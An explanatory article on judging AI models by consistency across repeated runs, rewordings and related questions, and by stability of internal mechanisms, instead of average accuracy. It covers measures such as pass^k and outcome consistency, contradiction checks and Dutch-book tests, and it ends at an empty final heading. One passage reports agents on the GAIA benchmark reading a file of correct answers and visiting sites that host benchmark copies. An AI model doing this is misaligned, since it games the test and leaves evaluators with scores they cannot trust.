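# Judging AI models by coherence across cases and stability of internal mechanisms instead of average accuracy

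## What does an average accuracy score leave out?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Developers train a large network of simple arithmetic units by adjusting the numbers inside it, often billions of them, until it predicts existing writing well. They then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Developers and their customers mostly compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The usual headline figure is the share of answers a model gets right. Several groups of researchers have proposed also checking whether a model gives compatible answers and reasons across related cases, and whether it works those cases out by the same internal process.

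These proposals have no single founder and no agreed name. Researchers use the terms consistency, reliability, robustness, coherence and circuit stability, sometimes for the same property and sometimes for different ones. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, surveyed work from 2019 to 2025 and found no common definition even of "consistency". Many researchers define the word to suit their own study, others leave it undefined, and some definitions contradict each other.

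Researchers use the term "mechanism" for the internal computation that turns a model's input into an output. Two programs for adding whole numbers show why it matters. One looks up each sum in a stored table, and the other adds column by column and carries. Both give the same answer for every sum in the table, so their accuracy on those sums cannot distinguish them. If a sum is missing from the table, the lookup program cannot answer. Researchers call success on cases unlike those in training or testing generalisation, and in this example it depends entirely on the mechanism.

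### From marked answers to a percentage

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 language-model benchmarks and treats each as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school math problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer short word problems, and the metric is exact match, which gives an answer one point if it equals the stored solution and zero otherwise. About 81% of the benchmarks in the review use exact matching at least in part. With T tasks and K runs of each, average accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by T × K.

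The same percentage can measure a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark or estimate its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. NIST's *New Report*, which the US standards institute released in February 2026, calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalised accuracy. One model can be clearly ahead on the benchmark even when there is too little evidence to tell which would do better on the wider population. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

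### Three systems that score 80%

Three hypothetical AI systems each attempt the same 100 tasks ten times, and all three score about 80%. System A gets the same 80 tasks right on all ten runs and the other 20 wrong on all ten. System B has an 80% chance of getting any task right on each run, so about 800 of its 1,000 answers are right. System C also gets 80 tasks right every time, but by a shortcut. For example, the tasks might be word problems, 80 of which contain a word such as "altogether" or "left" that happens to give away whether to add or subtract.

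A user who gives A the same sorts of task every week can find out which ones it fails, send those to a person, and stop checking the rest. This works for new tasks only if the 20 failures have something recognisable in common. With B, the user can't safely stop checking any task, because the chance that B gets a given task right ten times in a row is about 11%. But if the user can recognise a right answer on sight, and B's errors are independent from run to run, three attempts per task give B at least one right answer on about 99% of tasks, while A stays at 80% however often it tries.

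C gets the same mark as A on each of the 1,000 tasks, so re-running those tasks won't separate them. But C relies on giveaway words, and it is reduced to guessing when the problems are reworded to remove them. An evaluator can tell A from B by looking at their individual marks, which the average hides. Telling A from C takes new evidence, such as results on the reworded problems.

Even the margin of error depends on which system produced the score. Suppose the 100 tasks are a random draw from a large pool. Ten runs of A give the evaluator no more information than one, so A's 80% is based on 100 observations and has a 95% margin of error of about eight points either way. B's 80% is based on 1,000 observations, which reduces the margin to about two and a half points.

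*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) begins its case for other measures with the contrast between A and B. It argues that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent (a model that acts through software tools over many steps) that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. A similar contrast appears in real data. NIST describes two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%: word problems about small tables, and judgements on whether arguments are logically valid. Results on the table problems varied less from run to run on any single question, but more from one question to another. The table problems therefore look more like A and the logic problems more like B, though this compares two kinds of task, not two systems.

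*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares models by re-running the same 50 tasks, each of which already had a recorded result. Under identical conditions, the share of tasks whose outcome varied ranged from 18% for GPT-Sol to 46% for Sonnet. Yet the mean change over all the tasks was +0.03 or less for every model, because recorded successes tended to get worse when repeated, recorded failures tended to get better, and these changes cancelled out.

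*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study of agents on the benchmark CORE-Bench, also notes that equally accurate agents can differ in consistency, but in its small sample the more accurate agents were also more consistent. This is partly because a system that is right 99% of the time has little room to vary. Near the top of the scale, accuracy is therefore a fair proxy for consistency across repeated runs. It still wouldn't reveal C's shortcut, which could also have scored 99%.

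### Measurement reliability and validity

Test theory, the study of how to measure people by examinations, distinguishes measurement reliability from validity. Reliability is whether a procedure gives the same result when repeated, and validity is whether it measures what its makers intend. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) applies both to AI. An evaluator checks reliability by repeating a test with paraphrased prompts or different random seeds (the starting numbers for a program's chance choices), and checks validity by asking whether the test captures the intended quality. C's 80% is reliable because C gets the same score every time the evaluator repeats the test, but it is not a valid measure of arithmetic.

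The word "reliability" causes some confusion here because Rabanser and colleagues use it for a property of the agent, while test theorists use it for a property of the test. B is an unreliable system whose accuracy can be measured very reliably, since another thousand answers would again come out within a few points of 80%. A measure of instability can itself be unstable. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* reports two campaigns on Sonnet under the same configuration. In one, 25.3% of 87 tasks varied, and in the other, 46.0% of 50 tasks drawn from those 87 varied. A random draw of 50 would be expected to contain about 13 varied tasks, but the second campaign found 23. Anyone who wants to replace accuracy with a subtler measure therefore has to show that the new measure gives consistent results when repeated.

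Validity is harder to establish, and benchmark designers often do not try. Only 53.4% of the papers in Bean and colleagues' review offered any evidence that the benchmark measured its stated phenomenon. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, trace part of the problem to averaging. Averaging makes sense under psychologists' classical test theory, in which an observed score equals a true score plus a random error. If the errors have a mean of zero and are unrelated to ability, their average approaches zero as the number of questions grows.

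Jo and Wilson argue that AI errors shift systematically with the phrasing of a question, the sampling settings and the surrounding conversation. A benchmark usually contains only one phrasing of each question, and the same few people or the same automated pipeline wrote them all. Adding more questions in the same style would make the average steadier but no closer to the truth. Benchmarks are usually defended as engineering tools for quickly comparing versions of a model, not as careful measurements. Jo and Wilson accept that use but object when people treat the scores as findings about ability.

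### Four levels of structure

Evaluators can look for structure at four levels. *Repeat consistency* is how consistently a model gives the same result when it runs the identical task again, and there are several formulas for it. Repeat consistency distinguishes A from B.

*Variant consistency* is how far results stay the same when the evaluator changes a task in ways that should not matter, such as its wording or the order of its parts. C fails here if the evaluator happens to change the cue its shortcut depends on. Rabanser and colleagues also separate repetition from variation, calling them consistency and robustness, following practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Here too, an average can hide changes on individual questions. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, examines data from Zhang and colleagues, who added irrelevant context to benchmark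 questions and compared the scores before and after. Across 32 pairings of a model with a benchmark, the median change in the average score was under one percentage point, while the median change on individual questions was nearly seven. The pairings share questions and model families, so Reynolds treats them as one dataset rather than 32 separate confirmations.

*Cross-case coherence* is whether a model's answers and reasons in different but related cases fit together. If a model answers that Ann is older than Ben and that Ben is older than Carl, it should not answer elsewhere that Carl is older than Ann. Novikova and colleagues list logical relations like this alongside looser ones, such as consistency in moral values across situations. All these comparisons require only the model's outputs. The fourth level is the mechanism, where researchers need access to the model's internals to test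 whether the same computation, or the same circuit within the network, operates across the cases.

A good result at one level does not guarantee a good result at another. C performs perfectly when a question is repeated but fails when the question is reworded. A model could also handle every rewording of one question and still contradict itself on the next.

### Why the score underdetermines the mechanism

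Philosophers say that evidence underdetermines a conclusion when it fits several rival conclusions equally well. Reynolds applies this idea to benchmarks with a legal example. A model's success on a set of law questions is equally consistent with "general legal reasoning", "answering legal questions from a supplied text" and "recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources". All three descriptions fit every scored item, but they imply different results on a request that requires a live search for current authority. Adding more questions written to the same narrow rule may never show which description is right.

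In machine learning, the argument goes back at least to D'Amour and colleagues, who tested it experimentally in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training pipeline, meaning the data, network design and training procedure, underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on new test data from the same source. Engineers often treat such models as interchangeable because their test scores match. But when D'Amour and colleagues ran stress tests, which measure how a model behaves under conditions the ordinary test leaves out, models with equal scores behaved differently. An engineer who picks one of them by its test score therefore can't be sure of getting the one that holds up best when conditions change.

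The study distinguishes underspecification from a more familiar failure, in which bad data or a badly chosen training problem pushes every model from the pipeline in the wrong direction. Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, a plain-language account of the work, points out that behaviour can still vary between training runs after engineers have dealt with those known causes. An underspecified pipeline doesn't favour the good solution over the bad one, so the random seed determines which one a training run produces. Either problem could have produced System C.

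Newer work by He, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Same behavior, different mechanism*, looks directly at the mechanisms. They trained 30 small networks to track whether a string of binary digits contains an odd or even number of ones, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then searched each network for the smallest group of internal units that carries the answer, meaning that replacing the group's activity with its activity from another input nearly always changes the output to match. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. They also built a pair of networks, one with internal loops and one without, whose outputs match exactly at a chosen delay. Researchers who only set the input and read the output at that delay can't tell the two apart in any number of trials, but by recording a single internal unit they can do so at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

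A sceptic can fairly say that users need not care about a difference with no outward effect, and that seems right for the matched pair at the delay in question. The difference matters in practice when two mechanisms agree on the test but behave differently elsewhere, as the lookup table and the column-by-column program do. We can't tell from the unit counts alone which kind of difference the 30 networks have. The models of D'Amour and colleagues are better evidence on this point because they behaved differently under the stress tests.

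*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to the tests that developers now cite most often. It calls answer accuracy "an underdetermined proxy for reasoning", because a model can reach the same right answer by memorisation (reproducing text it has seen almost word for word), by comprehension (using learned associations that survive a paraphrase) or by reasoning. The paper defines reasoning as a search through intermediate steps, in which both the next step and when to stop depend on what the model has found so far. For example, one question in the popular benchmark MMLU asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof, and a model that has seen the definition only needs to recall it.

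What a question tests also depends on the model's training data. Nwadike and colleagues imagine one model that has seen three problems in the style of GSM8K and another that has seen 10,000. The first may well need to reason through the next problem, while the second may be able to complete a familiar pattern, yet both get the same mark for solving it.

Nwadike and colleagues propose grading the written steps along with the answer. The steps should be faithful, meaning that they reflect what the model actually relied on, and each step should be correct, which their guide calls validity, in a sense closer to logic than to test theory. One objection is that written steps can be a rationalisation after the fact, and in earlier experiments some answers stayed the same after substantial edits to the stated reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues reply that researchers should measure faithfulness instead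 of assuming it, by altering a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes. This is reasonable, but they concede much of the objection, because until a model passes such a test, its written reasoning is one more output that several mechanisms could have produced. They work with text anyway, partly because a single pass through a network of today's common designs has a fixed depth and cannot search for as long as a problem requires, and partly because developers do not share the internals of many leading models, so outside researchers often have nothing else to examine.

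## How is steadiness under repetition and rewording measured?

An evaluator can measure repeat consistency and variant consistency from the marks on a model's answers, without examining its internals or grading its written reasoning. Some researchers count how often every attempt succeeds. Others measure how much the attempts agree with each other, whether right or wrong, so a model that fails nearly everything can still score well.

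### The chance that every run succeeds

If a model has probability p of getting a task right on any one run, and its runs are independent, the chance that k runs all succeed is p^k. Averaging this chance over all the tasks in a benchmark gives the score called pass^k. A similar-looking score, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, which for a single task is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Pass^k was first used for agents in τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which an agent deals with a simulated customer and changes records in a database. According to The Working Prototype's *build for reliability*, the best agents on τ-bench's retail tasks succeeded less than half the time on a single run, and less than a quarter of the time when all eight runs had to succeed.

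Pass^k always lies between a^k and a, where a is average accuracy. If p is the success rate on a task, p^k is never larger than p, so pass^k can't exceed a. The lower limit is a^k because differences between tasks can only raise the average of p^k, a case of Jensen's inequality. For example, two tasks with success rates of 60% and 100% average 80%. The chances of succeeding twice are 36% and 100%, which average 68%, while two tasks at 80% each would give 64%.

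With 80% accuracy and k = 8, that range runs from about 17% to 80%. System A from the earlier example is at the top because it fails the same 20 tasks every time, while System B is at the bottom because it has an 80% chance of passing each task. The order reverses on pass@8, since only B gains from extra attempts.

Real models fall between the two. In *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) gave eight models 100 brainteasers that most adults would find easy, such as whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore when the boat needs repairing. Tang describes ten runs per question but counts 300 responses per model, and the scores for each five-question category are multiples of 1/15, so there were almost certainly three runs. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking averaged 80.3% and got 74.0% of the questions right every time. With k = 3, the possible range for the second figure was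 52% to 80%, so this model was much more like A than B. GPT-4o Mini averaged 39.7% and got 24.0% right every time, about halfway along its range.

The two scores can also rank models differently. Claude Haiku 4.5 had higher average accuracy than GPT-5.4 (74.3% to 70.7%) but answered fewer questions correctly every time (58% to 63%). A gap of five questions in 100 is weak evidence that GPT-5.4 is steadier, but someone choosing between them for unattended work would still want to see both scores.

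An evaluator who has run each task more than k times can estimate the chance that k runs all succeed by finding the share of possible sets of k runs in which every run succeeded. This is better than raising the observed success rate to the power k, which gives too high an estimate on average. If four of five runs succeeded and k = 2, six of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate is 0.60. Squaring the 80% success rate would give 0.64.

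Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend all-of-k reporting for AI generally, with conditions that benchmark tables often omit. A result applies only to the exact configuration tested, so changing the prompt, model or tool requires retesting the affected parts. They also cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. Multiplying success rates is safe for independent runs of one task, but it can give a badly wrong estimate for a team of agents whose mistakes share a cause.

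### Agreement between runs, right or wrong

A low pass^k can mean that a model is erratic or that it is weak. To separate the two, Rabanser and colleagues defined outcome consistency, which measures only whether repeated runs end the same way. They compute (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the observed success rate, and average over all tasks.

The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². With five runs, a task scores 1 if all the runs agree, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. System A scores 1, and B's true value is 0.36.

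A task that fails on every run also scores 1, since p = 0 and p = 1 give the same square. This is deliberate, because the measure captures whether a user can predict the result of a second attempt, and after five failures in a row the user can predict it quite well. That predictability makes System A easier to manage than B. However, an agent that fails every task also gets a perfect score, so outcome consistency means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

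Outcome consistency also still depends partly on accuracy. By the same reasoning as for pass^k, it can't fall below (2a − 1)², where a is average accuracy. An agent that is right half the time can score anywhere from 0 to 1, but one that is right 10% of the time scores at least 0.64, however erratic it is.

### Why five runs make an agent look steadier than it is

Evaluators estimate p from the success rate over K runs, which makes the score too high on average when K is small. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, and the estimate of 2p − 1 has variance 4p(1 − p)/K. The expected score for a task is therefore (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K, where the second term is the overestimate.

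If the agent gets a task right half the time, its true consistency on that task is 0. Five runs are unanimous with probability 1/16 and score 1. They split four to one with probability 5/16 and score 0.36, and split three to two with probability 10/16 and score 0.04. The average score is 0.2, which matches the formula. System B's true consistency is 0.36, but five runs would score about 0.49 on average.

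The inflation is largest for the least steady agents, which narrows the gaps between agents. It doesn't change their expected order if all agents have the same number of runs, but a score from three runs can't be compared directly with a score from ten. Multiplying the observed score by K, subtracting 1, and dividing by K − 1 corrects the inflation. For the coin-flip task, this turns 0.2 back into 0. Individual tasks can then have scores below zero, but this doesn't distort an average across tasks.

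Rabanser and colleagues came close to this correction by accident. Their preprint used a variance estimate designed for small samples, but divided it by the largest variance possible at each task's success rate instead of the fixed 0.25. For any task whose runs disagreed, the ratio was above 1 and the score fell below 0, so the software set it to 0. The measure was in effect the share of tasks whose runs all agreed. *New Paper*, the post announcing the preprint, reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75% on this basis.

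Four readers spotted the mistake. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's public scoreboard, the new formula is meant to describe the runs the team observed, not to estimate a hypothetical population. That choice is coherent and keeps every score between 0 and 1, but a company deciding whether to rely on an agent next month cares about runs that haven't happened yet, so the inflation matters to it. The corrected scores, averaged over two benchmarks, range from 0.55 to 0.87. They aren't directly comparable with the old ones, partly because the team also added newer models and repaired the test software.

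### Paths, costs and rewordings

Two runs can reach the same result by different routes. Rabanser and colleagues compare the routes of each pair of runs in two ways. They measure how similar the mix of actions is with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between distributions. They measure how similar the order is by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other and dividing by the length of the longer one. Suppose one run searches, reads and then calculates, while another reads, searches and then calculates. The mix is identical and scores 1. Turning one order into the other takes two edits, and each sequence has three actions, so the order scores 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33.

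Whether an agent should take the same route each time depends on the task. A consistent route makes the agent easier to audit, but trying different ones may help it find a better route or get round an unexpected obstacle. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and suggest leaving out the route measures where variety is useful.

Resource consistency covers cost, running time and the number of calls to outside software. For each, the team divides the standard deviation across runs by the mean, then averages these ratios and converts the result to a scale on which 1 means no variation. If the standard deviation is typically half the mean, the score is about 0.61. Even a perfectly accurate agent may be impossible to budget for if it uses 1,000 tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) on one run and 50,000 on an identical one.

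The robustness measures vary the test conditions instead of repeating the same test. Each score is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. In one test, each tool call has a 20% chance of triggering a simulated fault, such as a timeout. Another test changes the format of data but not its meaning, for instance from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". For prompt robustness, GPT-4o rewrites each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.

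The rewordings are supposed to keep the task the same, which is difficult. One question in the team's examples asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A sample rewording mentions France and then asks directly about Paris, so it gives away two steps that the original left to the agent. Rewordings like this can make an agent look more robust than it is, while garbled ones can make it look less robust.

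The ratio also compares two averages, so gains on some tasks can cancel losses on others, as they did in the data Reynolds examined. An agent could score a perfect 1 on prompt robustness while succeeding on a different set of tasks after the prompts are reworded. Comparing results task by task, as outcome consistency does, would reveal the difference.

### What 15 models scored

Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model worked as an agent on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The team used only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench, because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

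The protocol specifies five runs per task. The team set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, to zero for models that allowed it. Results still varied because of tiny rounding differences in the arithmetic, which depend on factors such as server load. Reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer, don't offer a temperature setting. They ran at their defaults, so they may have had an extra source of variation.

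The team's pages for individual agents, Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* and Princeton's *GPT-5.5*, give these scores on τ-bench for an early small model and a recent large one:

| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 20.5% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Same mix of actions | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Same order of actions | 0.61 | 0.82 |
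| Resource consistency | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Robustness to faults | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to changed formats | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.00 | 1.00 |

GPT-5.5's accuracy is almost four times Claude 3 Haiku's, but its outcome consistency is only 0.07 higher. The scores appear to rest on three runs of each of the 26 tasks, not five, because GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 runs but no whole number of successes in 130. If so, GPT-5.5's runs agreed on 21 tasks, and it got 18 or 19 tasks right every time. Claude 3 Haiku's runs agreed on 19 tasks, but it got at most three right every time. Pass^3, the share of tasks solved in all three runs, would then be around 70% for GPT-5.5 and no more than 12% for Claude 3 Haiku.

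An agent's accuracy limits how low its outcome consistency can be, and this accounts for most of the older model's lead in consistency on GAIA. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists Claude 3 Haiku, the older model, at 12.9% accuracy and 0.84 outcome consistency, and GPT-5.5 at 62.8% and 0.60. At those accuracies, the lowest possible consistency scores are about 0.55 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.07 for GPT-5.5. If each agent's score is rescaled so that its own minimum is 0 and the maximum is 1, Claude 3 Haiku scores 0.64 and GPT-5.5 scores 0.57.

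The study found, surprisingly, that small models are often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a problem, so their runs diverge more. That may well be true of the steps they take, but small models' outcomes are probably consistent partly because weak models fail the same hard tasks every time. The team gives the same explanation for why some models became more consistent on GAIA's harder questions.

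Across all 15 agents, the mix of actions was steadier than their order, with scores of 0.77 to 0.90 against 0.58 to 0.78, so agents tended to pick the same kinds of step but arrange them differently. Most agents also handled faults and changed formats well. Rewording caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where scores ran from 0.66 to 1.00. One agent with 68.5% accuracy scored 0.77, which implies it would get only about 53% of the reworded questions right. Rabanser and colleagues think τ-bench's short list of permitted actions limits the damage a misreading can do, while on the open web a slightly different reading can lead to a completely different search.

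The team mainly concludes that reliability improved much less than accuracy over two years of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The trend is believable, but two benchmarks, one with 26 tasks, are little evidence for a claim about the whole industry. The team also ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, the surrounding software that lets a model use tools, and says that another might give a different reliability profile.

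Repeated runs can't reveal that an agent is looking up the answers, a problem the team fixed on GAIA. The folder open to agents had contained a file with the correct answers, and in many cases agents had gone straight to websites that hosted copies of the benchmark. An agent that looks up the answer every time would, like System C, stay accurate and consistent over any number of repetitions.

### Easy questions, asked in several ways

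Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested repetition and variation together. Google released their benchmark in November 2026. It has 544 questions, some with images, covering 20 basic abilities. The questions come in families of four, each family built from one seed question. In one question, the model sees a picture of a neon sign and must list the colour of the third letter of each word.

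To find seeds, the team started with widely shared social-media posts about elementary mistakes by AI models, sorted the mistakes into narrow abilities, and wrote new questions for each ability. Each seed had to test a single ability. Reviewers also had to agree that it was easy to explain, that people could solve it without special knowledge, and that a leading model's failure on it would look absurd. At least one of five models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts. In total, 321 seeds met all the conditions.

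On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. They succeeded at least once on every family of related questions. When they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and the questions in a family, their average score fell to 85.8%, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%. Among the weakest results, one model succeeded at least once on almost every family but met this stricter standard on only about 19% of them.

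Much of the drop among the best models would be expected from random errors alone. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors falling at random, gets four answers in a row right about 89% of the time, and longer runs less often. A score of 86% could therefore occur without any special weakness in handling rewording. But it does show, as Kelly and colleagues point out, that 97% can mislead someone who needs a whole series of correct answers. The best models succeeded at least once on every family, so their failures on these questions are lapses in something they can do.

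The errors weren't spread evenly over the abilities, however. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, though that share partly depends on how many image questions the benchmark contains. In one example, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Longer reasoning helped much less on questions like this than on text and symbols, perhaps because it is little use to a model that has misread the picture. The 73% figure is still useful because an operator can tell when a task involves an image and arrange for someone to check it.

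The benchmark is harder for models than a random sample of easy questions would be, because the team kept only seeds that some model had already answered incorrectly. These percentages therefore don't estimate how often models fail at everyday questions. Some seeds will also have been included because a model had an unlucky run, and models should do better on those in a second test. The selection also becomes outdated quickly. Google reports significant progress on the benchmark over the previous six months in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, and invites the public to submit new questions that current models get wrong.

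## Can contradictions between answers reveal errors without an answer key?

An evaluator can find errors without an answer key by asking a model several questions whose answers have a known logical relation and looking for contradictions. This is useful because the measures described so far need marked answers, and often nobody knows which answers are right. For example, a forecast about 2035 can't be checked until 2035, and no person can reliably mark the judgements of a chess engine that beats every human player.

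### An idea from software testing

Software engineers faced this difficulty long before language models. A test oracle is their term for a way to decide whether a program's output is correct, and they call the lack of one the oracle problem. In 1998 Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed metamorphic testing, which gets around the problem by comparing related runs of a program. Suppose an engineer is testing a program that computes sines but doesn't know the sine of 1.2 to ten decimal places. The sine of x equals the sine of π − x, so the engineer can run the program on 1.2 and on π − 1.2. If the outputs differ by more than rounding error, the program has a bug.

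Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 such relations for language tasks from 44 papers. Many of them require the answer to stay the same when the input changes, for instance when it is paraphrased. Others require the answer to change in a particular way. If a model reads that Ann is Ben's cousin, it should also answer that Ben is Ann's cousin (symmetry), but if it reads that Ann is Ben's mother, it should answer that Ben is Ann's child. In transitive relations, two answers together determine a third. The team ran 36 of the relations on GPT-4 and two open models, in about 560,000 tests, and on average 18% of the tests failed. In one failure, GPT-4 answered that a statement had no clear relation to a short passage, and then, after a paraphrase, that the statement followed from it. An evaluator can tell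 that at least one of these answers is wrong without knowing which.

### What a contradiction proves

Suppose an evaluator gives a model N statements and their N negations and asks whether each is true. Exactly one statement in each pair is true, so a model that affirms both or denies both is wrong once. If the model contradicts itself on a fraction v of the pairs, at least vN of its 2N answers are wrong, which is an error rate of at least v/2. With 100 pairs and 20 contradictions, at least 20 of the 200 answers are wrong, or 10%.

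The error rate is v/2 + w, where w is the fraction of pairs in which the model affirms the false statement and denies the true one. The evaluator can't measure w without an answer key. In the example, w could be anywhere from 0 to 80%, so the error rate could be anywhere from 10% to 90%. Contradictions therefore reveal only the minimum error rate, and a model with no contradictions could still be wrong about everything.

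The minimum error rate implied by contradictions can also be far below the real one. A model that answers by tossing a coin contradicts itself on half the pairs, which proves an error rate of at least 25%, but its real error rate is 50%. Contradictions among three answers prove even less. If a model says that Ann is older than Ben, Ben is older than Carl, and Carl is older than Ann, only one of the three answers has to be wrong, so a fraction v of contradictory triples guarantees an error rate of at least v/3. These bounds hold when no answer belongs to more than one pair or triple, because otherwise a single error could cause several contradictions.

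Some relations are easy to satisfy by luck. The rule "if A, then B" fails for only one of the four possible pairs of answers, so a model that answers by coin toss passes 75% of the time. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, correct for this by subtracting the chance score and dividing by the largest possible gain over chance. A score of 80% on "if A, then B" then becomes (0.80 − 0.75)/(1 − 0.75), or 0.2. They found that models that had only been pretrained did poorly on tests of negation and mutual exclusivity, and that larger models satisfied some constraints less often than smaller ones.

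Fully trained models still fail simple-looking negations. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model got the ordinary question right, it gave the same answer to the negated one 37% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. The rate was about 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. Models were also more likely to repeat an answer when they were more confident of it, although knowing the answer well ought to make it easier to exclude. The researchers screened the questions for grammar and ambiguity, but people rarely ask questions like the negated ones, and I would expect lower rates for negation in ordinary prose.

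### Incoherent probabilities and guaranteed bets

A similar argument works when a model states probabilities. Suppose it gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning an election and gives "anyone else wins" 70%. These add up to 120%, while any coherent pair adds up to 100%. The amounts by which the two forecasts exceed a coherent pair must therefore add up to 20 points, so at least one forecast is off by at least half the excess, or 10 points. The smallest possible repair lowers both by 10 points, to 40% and 60%.

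The same quantity is the profit a gambler could guarantee by treating the forecasts as prices. The gambler sells half a ticket on each outcome, where a full ticket pays 1 if the outcome happens. The sales bring in 0.25 + 0.35 = 0.60, and the gambler pays out 0.50 whoever wins, which leaves a profit of 0.10, or d/2. Philosophers and economists call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a set of probabilities allows no Dutch book exactly when it fits some probability distribution. It follows, as *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) points out, that if no set of bets guarantees a profit, no other test of coherence can find a fault in the same answers.

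Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the general version of the d/2 rule. They find the coherent set of forecasts closest to the model's, measured by the largest gap between any two corresponding forecasts. That gap equals the biggest profit a gambler can guarantee per unit staked. In one of their examples, a model assigned probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges of a stock's return, but 0.8167 to the combined range. The first two add up to 0.0334 less than the third. Splitting that difference evenly across the three forecasts gives 0.0111 each, so at least one forecast is off by at least 0.0111, and the gambler can guarantee a profit of 0.0111 per unit staked.

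Repairing a contradiction also guarantees a small gain in accuracy. Forecasters usually measure error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Moving the election forecasts to 40% and 60% lowers their average Brier score by d²/4, or 0.01, whoever wins. For comparison, a forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 and never fails a negation check.

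### Models that outperform their judges

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed these tests for systems whose answers people can't mark. The clearest case was Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine far stronger than any human. Rotating a board with no pawns and no castling doesn't change who should win. Leela rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Across 200,000 positions of this kind, rotation changed its rating by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In one position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's winning chances at 68% and recommended a rook move, but after that move its estimate was 0%.

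Giving Leela eight times as much search cut failures by a factor of three to about seven. But an algorithm that searched for positions that cause failures found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling. A low rate of contradictions on randomly chosen questions is therefore weak evidence about the worst cases.

The team also tested forecasts by GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and legal decisions, such as whether to grant bail, where people may never agree on the right answer. In 10.9% of GPT-4's forecast pairs, the probabilities of an event and its opposite added up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2, compared with 52.6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. By the d/2 rule, at least one forecast in each of those pairs was off by more than 0.1. GPT-4 did much worse on Bayes' rule, which links the chance of A given B to the chance of B given A, with strong violations in 58.8% of cases. Random variation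 between runs explained less than a fifth of the strong violations in the paraphrase test.

Fluri and colleagues then told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question first and answer both together. Strong negation violations fell to 2.9%, but paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and consistency with Bayes' rule did not improve. The instruction seems to have helped only with negation, the check it was written for.

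### Does inconsistency track forecast error?

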